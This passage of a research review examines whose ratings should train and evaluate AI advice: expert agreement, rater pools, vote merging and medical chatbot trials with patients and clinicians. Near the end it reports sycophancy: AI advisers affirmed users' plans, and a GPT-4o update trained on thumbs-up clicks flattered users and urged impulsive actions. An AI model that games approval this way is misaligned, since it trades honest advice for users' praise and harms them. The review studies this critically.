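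Jafari and colleagues interpret this as principled disagreement. In their account, one psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and Rater C emphasised the user's culture. They doubt that more training or discussion would help, because it might only teach the psychiatrists to conform and it assumes that there is a correct answer to find. As one psychiatrist said, "There's no blood test for a good response." If the disagreement is principled, averaging the scores would produce a standard that none of the three holds.

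This is persuasive for boundaries, where a single rule explains most of Rater C's scores. But the rule also suggests that the instructions were incomplete. A clearer scale could have asked whether the reply explicitly says it comes from an AI, and the psychiatrists would probably have agreed on that. They could have debated separately whether every reply needs such a statement.

For the other qualities, the evidence for principled disagreement is weaker. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how much their scores would have changed a week later. Jafari and colleagues also interpret the two harm scales inconsistently. They describe 5 as the best score on every scale, but take Rater C's high scores on these two, 4.73 and 4.78, to mean that Rater C saw the most harm. If 5 means best, Rater C saw the least harm, which doesn't fit their description of Rater C as consistently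 strict.

A low ICC can also make a disagreement look larger than it is. If most replies are similar in quality, even small differences between raters will produce a low ICC. On average, the psychiatrists' scores were only about half a point from the mean of the three. This distance varied little by topic, averaging 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for those about ADHD.

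The ICC used here also counts it as disagreement when one rater is consistently stricter than another. This matters more for a developer who uses absolute scores, for example to block every reply rated below 3, than for one who trains a reward model on comparisons, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same reply. The study doesn't report how often the psychiatrists would have preferred the same reply. Rater C would mostly have judged the replies equal on boundaries.

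The choice of statistic can matter even more. In Pfohl and colleagues' study, physicians' agreement on whether answers were biased was 0.74 by Randolph's kappa but only 0.09 by Krippendorff's alpha. These figures imply that two physicians gave the same verdict about 87% of the time. Randolph's kappa compares this with the 50% expected from coin flips. Krippendorff's alpha compares it with the roughly 86% expected if the physicians had reported bias just as often but at random. That second baseline is high mainly because they reported bias in only 8% of their ratings, so two physicians would usually both have said "no bias" by chance. The physicians therefore agreed on most answers but rarely agreed on which ones were biased.

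With these cautions, the table compares how well professionals agreed in four of the studies. The values for Afolabi and colleagues' physicians and Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists are for a single rater. Afolabi and colleagues reported 0.49 for the average of five physicians, which corresponds to about 0.16 for one.

| | Who rated | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | Eight qualities, from 1 to 5 | ICC 0.09–0.30 |
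| Afolabi and colleagues | 5 physicians | Qualities such as accuracy, from 1 to 5 | ICC about 0.16 |
| Chi and colleagues | 2 trained annotators | Presence and strength of behaviours | Kappa 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 |
| Prakash and colleagues | 2 researchers | Completeness and safety, using a codebook | Kappa 0.75 and 0.73 |

Agreement was higher when raters looked for something specific in the text than when they judged how good an answer was. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern in *When Large Language Models Are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. They had experts annotate 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. The experts generally agreed well, but their agreement varied with how clear, complex and subjective each item was. Chi and colleagues' annotators fit this pattern, since it is fairly easy to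 see that a reply names the user's feelings and harder to decide whether a sympathetic sentence also accepts the user's version of events.

### Putting the standard in writing

Prakash and colleagues reached their relatively high agreement partly because of how they prepared. For each answer, the two researchers first agreed on authoritative sources, such as guidance from domestic violence organisations, and scored the answer against them using a written codebook. After coding 30 answers together to check their agreement, they divided up the rest and reviewed each other's ratings. The psychiatrists also had written scales, but no agreed sources for what a good reply should contain.

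The strongest case for expert standards is HealthBench, a much larger effort of this kind that Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025. They had 262 physicians, who had practised across 60 countries, write rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, with more than 48,000 criteria in all. Criteria can add or subtract points, and a model checks whether an answer meets each one. This replaces one broad question about an answer's quality with many narrower ones, the kind on which experts tend to agree.

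The researchers used GPT-4.1 as the judge and compared its verdicts with physicians' verdicts on the same answers, using criteria that several physicians had endorsed. They scored individual physicians the same way. GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician in five of the seven conversation themes. This shows that a model can apply the physicians' criteria about as consistently as physicians do. It also shows that physicians don't apply them identically, because the judge couldn't have done better than the average physician if the physicians had agreed perfectly.

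A rubric can also account for missing context, up to a point. One of HealthBench's themes is whether the model asks for information it needs. A physician writing a rubric for the headache question could give points for asking about kidney disease, but only by thinking of it in advance. If the rubric gives no points for asking what the user can afford, or which painkillers have already failed, an answer that ignores these things won't lose points for it.

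Raters can also agree that an answer meets a criterion but disagree about whether the criterion belongs in the rubric. Rater A and Rater C could both confirm that a reply contains no reminder that it comes from an AI. The reply would lose points for this if Rater C wrote the rubric, but might lose none if Rater A did. A very consistent judge would then apply one psychiatrist's view to every reply, and a high reliability figure would not show that the other psychiatrist disagreed.

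### Why raters disagree

The disagreements in these studies have at least four possible causes, and each suggests a different test.

| Cause | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing knowledge** | A rater doesn't know that a claim about skin thickness is false | Explain the point and ask for a new rating |
| **Missing context** | Two psychiatrists picture different users | Give both the same facts about the user |
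| **Different questions** | Experts score completeness, survivors score difficulty | Have both groups use both scales |
| **Different values** | One psychiatrist wants every reply to include a disclaimer | See whether the disagreement survives the other three tests |

None of the studies ran these tests in full, so their explanations for the disagreements remain partly guesswork. Jafari and colleagues attribute the psychiatrists' disagreements mainly to values, but their interviews suggest that missing context also contributed. One psychiatrist said that rating a reply meant imagining who would receive it, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." The doctors in the painkiller example likewise voted differently depending on which patient they had in mind.

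Even the dispute over disclaimers may depend partly on how much the raters knew about the users. Rater C defended the strict standard by pointing out that nobody knew how isolated the users were, whom they might consult or what help they could get. If Rater C had known that a particular user was already seeing a therapist, a reminder to see a professional might have seemed less important. The raters could therefore be disagreeing about how cautious to be when facts are missing, rather than about values.

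Some missing facts can come only from the person concerned. One survivor in Prakash and colleagues' study read advice to get a separate phone plan and replied that this would be hard because their spouse paid the bills and would want to know why. The advice is sound in general, and neither more expertise in phone security nor more professional raters would reveal this obstacle. It came out only because the survey let people explain their scores and this survivor imagined following the advice at home.

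When raters' values differ, someone has to decide whose view should count, and averaging the scores settles this without anyone noticing. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they rate, so that developers can keep scores from different approaches apart. They also point out that patients and carers, as well as psychiatrists, have a claim to be heard and might hold other views. In some projects, the people affected write the criteria, and in some trials, patients rate their own conversations.

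In the painkiller example, telling the doctor about the kidney disease and the patient about the risk would remove most of the disagreement. A patient who has tried acetaminophen without success might still want to take one ibuprofen tablet before an important day at work, and a doctor might advise against it. Both would know the same facts but disagree about how much risk a day without a headache is worth.

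## Training experiments that change who is in the rater pool

Developers recruit raters, drop some of them, merge the votes of those who disagree and run a training algorithm on the result. A judgment can lose influence at each of these steps, whoever the raters are.

In the painkiller example, the 20% of users with kidney disease vote against ibuprofen if they know the risk. If only 5% of raters have the disease, the share of votes against ibuprofen drops to 5%. A quality check that removes raters who often disagree with the others would lower it further. Kidney patients also lose influence if the developer keeps only the majority verdict on each pair. Even in a pool that matches the users, they are in the majority about 10% of the time with three raters per pair, and about 6% of the time with five. Training then pushes the chatbot towards the higher-scoring drug, so it may end up recommending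 acetaminophen to hardly anyone.

### Models trained on different groups' feedback

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested several of these steps by training models on real ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific, and each person rated five answers for toxicity, helpfulness, stereotypical bias, sensitivity and emotional awareness (recognising the user's feelings). The dataset has 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three raters per answer. All the questions concerned gender. A chatbot without safety training wrote the answers, sometimes with instructions to respond as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

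Screening removed about a quarter of the recruits for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes or showing signs of careless answering, such as giving the same rating for all five qualities. That last rule probably removes many careless people, but it could also remove someone who felt neutral about everything.

Ali and colleagues report that men rated the same answers 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages come from odds ratios, so they overstate how far apart the ratings were. If half of the women called an answer toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 45% of the men did.

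To test whether such differences affect a trained model, the researchers took equal numbers of ratings from two groups and trained a separate copy of a model on each set. They did this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which adjusts a chatbot towards the preferred answer in each pair without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked each answer as emotionally aware or not. The table shows the differences, pooled across the seven models.

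| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Liberals minus conservatives** | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| **White minus Black participants** | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
| **Women minus men** | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

Ali and colleagues summarise these as differences of 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points. For emotional awareness, about five more answers in every hundred passed. The low p-values make chance an unlikely explanation. The effects were also specific to the quality the group had rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's did not noticeably change emotional awareness.

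In each comparison, the group that judged the original answers more leniently produced the model that scored worse. Conservative and Black participants had found the original answers more emotionally aware, and the models trained on their feedback scored lower for emotional awareness. Men had found the answers less toxic, and the models trained on their feedback scored as more toxic. A plausible reason is that raters who already find an answer acceptable identify fewer problems for training to correct.

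It is harder to say which models were better. Two human experts checked 50 of GPT-4o-mini's scores and agreed 85% of the time. Random scoring errors would mostly cancel out when comparing two models, but a consistent preference for one group's style would not. The experiment also didn't ask Black participants to judge the model trained on Black participants' feedback, which they might have found more emotionally aware than GPT-4o-mini did. The results are good evidence that the make-up of a rater pool affects a model's behaviour, but they don't show whether a group gets better answers from a model trained on its own ratings.

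### Keeping, averaging or outvoting disagreement

Ali and colleagues merged toxicity ratings in five ways, trained models on the merged ratings, and compared each model with the untrained one. Raters had scored the same answer differently in about 85% of cases.

| How the ratings were merged | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| **Keep every rating** | −0.242 |
| **Average the ratings and round** | −0.229 |
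| **Take the majority vote** | −0.158 |
| **Pick one rater at random** | −0.146 |
| **Keep only unanimous answers** | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The gap of 0.084 is more than twice the gap between women's and men's feedback, so in this study how the ratings were combined mattered more than which group gave them.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. That may be right, but averaging also removes the disagreement and worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The useful information that majority voting loses might be how strongly a rater objects. If two raters give an answer a toxicity rating of 1 and a third gives it a 5, the majority rating is 1, while the rounded average is 2.

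Ties may also explain part of the gap. With two or three raters and five possible scores, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. Three raters scoring at random would all give different scores 48% of the time. Real ratings are less scattered, but for many answers majority voting may still have meant picking a rater at random, which would explain why the two methods did about equally well. The weak result for unanimous answers may come from a lack of data, because only about 260 of the 1,761 answers would have qualified.

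Even averaging the ratings would not protect the kidney patients. Suppose raters compare the two drugs on a five-point scale from −2 (acetaminophen much better) to +2 (ibuprofen much better). The 80% of raters who are healthy choose +1, and the 20% with kidney disease choose −2. The average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = +0.4, so ibuprofen still wins. It would lose only if more than a third of the raters had kidney disease, because the scale stops at −2 and can't record a harm of −100.

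Training on finer rating scales reduced toxicity somewhat more, by 0.242 with five-point ratings, 0.225 with three-point ratings and 0.198 with two-point ratings. However, the researchers made the coarser ratings by converting the five-point ones, and the two-point version had less data because they dropped the neutral ratings from it.

The choice of training algorithm also made a large difference. When Ali and colleagues trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) reduced it by only 0.020. In GRPO, the chatbot writes several answers and training reinforces those that score above average. Other settings might have narrowed the gap, but a developer could still recruit a balanced pool and see little effect from it because of the algorithm.

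### Removing inconsistent raters

Developers may also want to remove raters whose judgments seem unreliable. The position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings don't record a preference. People answer because someone asked them to, or they form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

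The reactor example comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests were. In this dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. People's ratings of the two requests in a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

They then simulated a developer keeping only the more consistent half of the raters. For each request, they repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority view on whether it was harmful. Their main reported result is that removing inconsistent raters flipped this label for 18.6% of requests. But their appendix lists only 17 flipped labels, which is 11% of the 150 requests. Another 11 labels flipped when they kept only the less consistent half, and the 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts.

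Even 11% is probably higher than in a typical dataset, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, for which a few votes can change the label. Removing half the raters at random would also flip some of these labels. Ghafouri and colleagues say that filtering shifts the average harm rating by 13.2 points. But 13.2 points is the difference between the two halves, so removing one half would shift the overall average by only about half as much.

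The measure of inconsistency is a more serious problem for personal advice. It grouped requests into themes such as self-harm and compared the variation in each rater's scores within a theme to the variation in a random selection of that rater's scores. But requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who gives a low score to a research question about self-harm and a high score to a request for instructions may be judging well, yet the variation counts as inconsistency. By the same measure, a doctor who approves ibuprofen for most headaches but rejects it for kidney patients would look less reliable than one who approves it for everyone.

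Asking people the same question twice avoids this problem. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people chose which of two answers they would rather receive, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. Those ten preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the strong preferences. In the painkiller example, that rule would help the minority, because the developer would discard the votes of healthy users, who only slightly prefer ibuprofen, and keep those of the kidney patients.

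Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers repeat 5–8% of each rater's items. They did not train a reward model on filtered ratings and leave open whether filtering would improve one. They found that age, income, politics and similar traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so recruiting different kinds of people is unlikely to remove it.

### Who gets to choose, and from what

In the experiments on toxicity and harm, people rated other people's questions. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold their own conversations with 21 models and rate the replies. These raters knew the situations behind their own questions. However, the researchers steered many conversations towards values and controversial topics and asked the models to keep replies under about 50 words, so the ratings provide little evidence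 about medical or financial advice.

Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to simulate letting a small panel choose one model for everybody. Panels of 10 people tended to choose worse than panels of 100. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 White Americans chose models that suited the US population slightly better on average but suited non-White people worse. No choice could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model won less than half the time when people compared it with three others.

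The answers that raters choose between matter as well as who the raters are. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers that expressed different values, such as religious or secular comfort after a loss. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models. The models' English answers covered only 41% of the range of people's preferences, because nearly all of them leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression.

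Limited variety in a model's answers limits what any rater pool can teach. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average, so raters who wanted such an answer usually couldn't choose one. Four common alignment methods worked poorly for teaching models these values from PRISM's answers, even though PRISM includes replies from 21 models. Asking one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%, and the same alignment methods then worked much better. The researchers used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

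For personal advice, the answers that raters see may be missing one that asks the user a question. If every answer to the headache question names a drug without first asking about other health problems, even a doctor who knows about the kidney disease cannot reward the chatbot for asking.

### Why a demographic group is a poor substitute for context

Ali and colleagues varied the gender, politics and ethnicity of the people who supplied the feedback. A developer can't learn a particular user's situation from any of these traits. Even in a group with twice the usual rate of kidney disease, most people wouldn't have it. A rater who has kidney disease also doesn't know whether a stranger asking about a headache has it.

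Members of the same group also disagreed considerably with each other. Within each of the six groups, Krippendorff's alpha for the toxicity ratings was only 0.33 to 0.44. In the PluriHarms ratings, people's demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in how harmful they found the requests. Allowing for combinations of traits raised this to about 7%, while features of the requests explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation in their data lay between requests, which left less for traits to explain.

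Raters who share a user's demographics can still know a little of the user's context. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared the emotions writers reported in their own texts with the emotions outsiders inferred. The outsiders were often wrong, but those demographically similar to the writer did better. Language models did better than human outsiders in nearly every comparison, and telling the models the writer's demographics improved their answers only marginally. Emotions are also easier to infer from a text than a kidney disease that the writer never mentions.

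Some disagreements between raters would disappear if the person who asked the question rated the answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues found that raters sometimes disagreed because two answers assumed different levels of expertise in the user. The user could settle this, but a more diverse pool of outsiders would only add guesses about how much the user knows.

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on serving people with different preferences, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) take a similar view of demographic labels. They consider the labels useful for defining and checking whose views a model represents, but not for assuming that a group has one viewpoint. They sort the people whose preferences a model should match into whole populations, countries and regions, and subgroups. They do not sort raters by what they know about the case, and they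 treat fitting answers to one individual as a separate problem.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have trained one reward model on context holders' ratings and another on experts' ratings of the same answers, or on mixtures of the two. Several projects come close:

- *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) compares reward models trained on general preferences with ones that also learned from counselling preferences. The added data improved predictions on both kinds of question, but it changed the questions as well as the judgments.
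- *MentalHospital* (2026) trains a model judge on clinicians' preferences about psychiatric consultations, which makes it an example of an expert pool.
- *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes to learn from cases where clinicians override an AI recommendation, giving more weight to more capable clinicians. A clinician who overrides advice about their own patient has both context and expertise, so these data would not separate the two.

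A direct test would start with people who have real questions about their health or money. Several models would answer each question, and at least one answer would ask for missing facts before giving advice. Four people would then compare the answers on the same scale: the person who asked, an outside lay rater, a professional who sees only the text and a professional who knows the case. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) offers a partial model. Users rated their own conversations, and three outsiders answered the same rating questions while imagining themselves as the user.

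The researchers would train an identical reward model on each set of ratings and on several mixtures, using the same number of comparisons each time. The proportions in a mixture could matter a great deal. Suppose a pool is 55% users and 45% doctors, who consider the whole range of possible patients and always choose acetaminophen. If all the kidney patients know the risk, 80% of users vote for ibuprofen, which loses with 44% of the total vote. If three quarters of the kidney patients don't know the risk, 95% of users vote for ibuprofen, which wins with 52%. The same mixture could therefore train a reward model to favor opposite advice depending on how much the users understand, so the experiment should measure that understanding separately.

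Each reward model would also need two versions. One would receive the user's relevant facts. The other would receive only the conversation, so it would have to rank the drugs the same way for everyone who typed the same question. If users' ratings led to good advice only in the version with the facts, the main problem would be the missing input. If they led to poor advice in both versions, while ratings from professionals who knew the cases led to good advice, the more likely problem would be that users had not understood what their own facts implied.

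The final test should use new people and new questions. Professionals who know the new cases would check the resulting chatbots' advice for errors. Several weeks later, the users would report whether they had followed the advice and what had happened.

Such a test would need about 900 separate questions per chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one chatbot that gave acceptable advice 80% of the time and another that did so 85% of the time. That difference is about the size of Ali and colleagues' largest group effect. The researchers could use fewer questions if they gave both chatbots the same ones, or if they chose questions where an unstated fact often changes the answer. Choosing such questions would make the effect of context look larger than it is in everyday use, so the researchers would also need an ordinary sample of questions to estimate how often context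 matters.

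## Trials with real users and lessons from deployed systems

Google has run a trial with two of the four kinds of rater that such an experiment would need. Patients rated their own conversations with a chatbot, and clinicians rated many of the same conversations from the text alone.

### Patients and clinicians rate the same conversations

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that helps people prepare for a medical appointment. The chatbot asks about their health, explains what will probably happen at the visit, gives general information, suggests topics to raise and writes a summary. The researchers randomly assigned users of the Google Health app, in a ratio of 1:2:2, to a control chatbot with minimal instructions, the preparation chatbot or a more concise version of it. All three ran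 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they differed mainly in their instructions. The 802 participants, all American adults, held 866 conversations.

Patients returned 460 surveys right after their conversations. Clinicians reviewed 272 completed conversations without knowing which chatbot was used, and scored each step of the preparation from 1 to 5. The table combines the two versions of the preparation chatbot and shows how often the ratings were 4 or 5. A clinician's review counted toward this figure only if every step that applied scored at least 4.

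| | Rated by | Control | Preparation chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Comprehensive** | Clinicians | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| **Fits the patient's health and goals** | Clinicians | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| **Medically safe** | Clinicians | 96.4% | 93.7% |
| **Feels prepared for the visit** | Patients | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| **Knows what to ask** | Patients | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| **Satisfied with the chatbot** | Patients | 62.0% | 74.0% |

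All of these differences except the one for safety are statistically significant, so both groups favoured the preparation chatbot. But when Tan and colleagues compared the two kinds of rating for each conversation, they found no significant correlation between any survey answer and any clinical rating. They conclude that patient satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality and that evaluations need to measure both.

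The two findings are compatible. If the ratings were otherwise unrelated, gains of this size would produce a correlation of only about 0.03 across all the conversations. A developer choosing between the chatbots would have made the same choice from either group's ratings. A reward model, however, learns from comparisons of individual answers, so it could have learned quite different things from each group.

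The finding of "no significant correlation" is also weaker than it sounds, because the researchers tested whether each correlation was above 0.3, which they count as moderate, rather than above zero. A real but weak correlation of 0.2 would almost certainly have failed this test. The researchers don't report how many conversations had both ratings or how strong a correlation they could have detected. At most 268 conversations had both, because the control group returned only 79 surveys but had 83 clinical reviews. With 268 conversations, a true correlation would have to be about 0.43 to have an 80% chance of passing, and higher still after the correction for testing many pairs. With half as many, it would have to be about 0.48.

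Random error in the ratings also weakens any real correlation between them. The correlation researchers can expect to see is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If a clinician's rating had a reliability of 0.16, like a single physician's in Afolabi and colleagues' study, and a patient's had 0.7, even perfect underlying agreement would appear as a correlation of about 0.33. Tan and colleagues gave their clinicians specific criteria for each step, so the clinicians' reliability was probably higher than 0.16. But every summary got a 5 for safety, which made a correlation impossible to calculate, and patients had very few unsafe conversations to notice.

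The practical advice still holds despite these objections. Nearly all the estimated correlations lay between −0.3 and 0.3, and even at 0.3 one rating accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other, so a patient's rating would be a poor substitute for a clinician's. The data don't support Tan and colleagues' stronger statement that perceived helpfulness and clinical quality are independent. The two groups also answered different questions, since patients reported how ready they felt and clinicians checked whether the chatbot had covered what it should. A patient can't easily notice a question that the chatbot never asked, and clinicians found the most room for improvement in the step where it asks questions.

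The trial can't show who judged better when the ratings differed. Only 59 respondents to a survey two weeks later had seen a clinician, too few to reveal much about whether the preparation had worked. The clinicians also rated how well the suggested topics fitted the patient by checking whether the topics used the information the patient had given. If someone with kidney disease never mentioned it, the chatbot could ignore it and still get full marks for fit. The clinicians never reviewed the 42.3% of conversations that ended before the last step, and some of those patients may have left because the chatbot was no help.

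### Advice that gets lost between the model and the user

Patients are the best judges of whether they feel prepared. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested the harder task of using a chatbot to work out what might be wrong and where to go for help. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

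The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in these scenarios. Three groups each used one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

Given the full scenarios, the models alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

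In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, about 26 percentage points less often than when they worked alone. Bean and colleagues take this as a sign that participants hadn't passed on all the necessary facts. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition even less often, by at least another 34 percentage points.

This second drop is the more direct evidence of how well users judge advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked suggestions at random. Part of the drop occurs because a shorter list has fewer chances of including a correct condition. But even with every fact of the case in front of them, participants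 could hardly tell which suggestions fitted it.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to find out what participants had left out. In 16, the first message gave only part of the information needed. Participants mentioned more symptoms later in 7 of those 16, sometimes because the model asked, and added none in the other 9. One participant seems to have held facts back on purpose, to check the model's suggestions against them. Thirty conversations are too few to reliably estimate how often any of this happens.

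Two participants show how much one fact can matter. Both had the same scenario, which described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke. One told GPT-4o that the worst headache ever had come on suddenly, and got advice to go to the emergency room. The other got advice to rest in a dark room and consider an over-the-counter painkiller. Bean and colleagues describe the messages as very similar and treat the case as an example of inconsistent models. In The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), Bean commented that "very, very small words make very big differences."

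StatsChat (2026), a New Zealand statistics blog, points out that the second participant hadn't mentioned that the headache began suddenly, which is a sign of a very serious event. On this reading, the model mainly lacked a fact, although it could have asked how the headache began. The participant had read about the sudden onset in the scenario but apparently didn't realise how much it mattered, like the kidney patient who asks about painkillers without mentioning the disease.

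The participants weren't quite context holders, because they were acting out a script. The script already described the symptoms, whereas real patients have to notice and describe them themselves. But real patients can answer questions that a script doesn't cover, and they have more reason to be careful than participants paid £2.25. It isn't clear whether real patients would do better or worse overall.

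Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time, clearly more often than people did. Their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios people would get wrong, and their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to people's. A developer who tested a chatbot only on simulated users could easily have missed the problem.

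### Newer systems and real patients

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the models they used are now far behind the best ones. No published trial seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models. A better model might prompt users for the missing facts or explain its suggestions more clearly. But Bean and colleagues raise the possibility that better models might only widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people get from it.

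*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covers a newer product, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, but the test used 60 written cases and no users. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. When the researchers added friends or relatives who played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases often changed, mostly towards less urgent care. So a user who truthfully adds "my sister thinks it's nothing" may get worse advice because of it.

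Real patients took part in a study of AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients before their appointment. Such interviews are a large part of ordinary medicine. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 models. Among the 98 patients who kept their appointment, its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis 90% of the time and put it first 56% of the time. These results aren't comparable with the much lower ones from participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment,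 because Brodeur and colleagues scored AMIE's own list, not what patients understood from it. Their study also had no control group.

Physicians who didn't know the source of each treatment plan rated AMIE's plans about as appropriate and safe as those of the clinic's doctors, but rated the doctors' plans higher for practicality and cost-effectiveness. The doctors had met the patients and could read the AMIE conversation beforehand, and this extra context may explain part of the difference. The doctors may also have known better what was easy to arrange at their clinic.

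Patients were very satisfied with AMIE, but their ratings are weak evidence of whether they would have caught its mistakes. A physician watched every chat on a video call, then spoke to the patient and corrected any errors before the patient filled in the survey. In one case, AMIE said that a patient's surgery was still to come when it had already happened. The patient surely knew that, but the study wasn't designed to test whether patients would object to such an error on their own.

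The study also shows how little a patient's record can reveal. The researchers had to exclude two patients during their chats, one because of pregnancy and the other because of a mental health problem. In both cases, the reason on file for the appointment was not what the patient wanted to discuss. A doctor rating the advice from that file would have judged it without knowing the patient's actual concern.

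### Liking advice and acting on it

High ratings don't necessarily mean that advice affects what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed it with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some had no advice. The lottery was real, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

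Participants rated the AI's advice about 0.9 standard deviations higher in quality than the human advice, and rated it higher by similar margins for trustworthiness and how convincing it was. They also found it more sycophantic. An analysis of the chats supported this impression, with 87% of the AI advisers affirming what the person planned to do, compared with 47% of the human advisers.

Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. However, the study was too small to rule out that AI advice lowered donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice.

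The donations may have been similar partly because the advice was similar. When they suggested an amount, the AI advisers recommended £36.70 on average and the human advisers £35.90. When asked for its own decision outside a conversation, the model gave all £97 to the charity in all 20 attempts. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model accommodated the user's point of view, so testing it without users would have given a misleading picture of its advice.

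Flattery doesn't fully explain the high ratings either. Among people who talked to the AI, those who found it more sycophantic rated its advice only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.25. The AI also wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and gave more facts and reasons, so users may have been rewarding effort.

These participants knew their own finances and values, and the decision had no correct answer for an expert to supply. The experiment is therefore a fairly clean test of what users' ratings mean when they hold all the relevant knowledge. Even then, the ratings predicted behaviour poorly. People in the AI group reported a slightly greater change of mind than people in the human group, but their donations did not show this difference.

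The result may not carry over to medical advice. Most people can form a view on how much to give to charity before asking anyone, and in this study their initial choice strongly predicted their final one. Someone who has no idea which painkiller to take starts without such a choice, so advice may influence them more. Maier and colleagues also cite earlier work in which many people reported following a chatbot's personal advice. Recommending ibuprofen to a kidney patient does no harm if the patient ignores it, so developers who want to measure harm need to find out what users did as well as how they rated the answer.

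### When thumbs-up clicks became a reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, that gave users' ratings more weight in training. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

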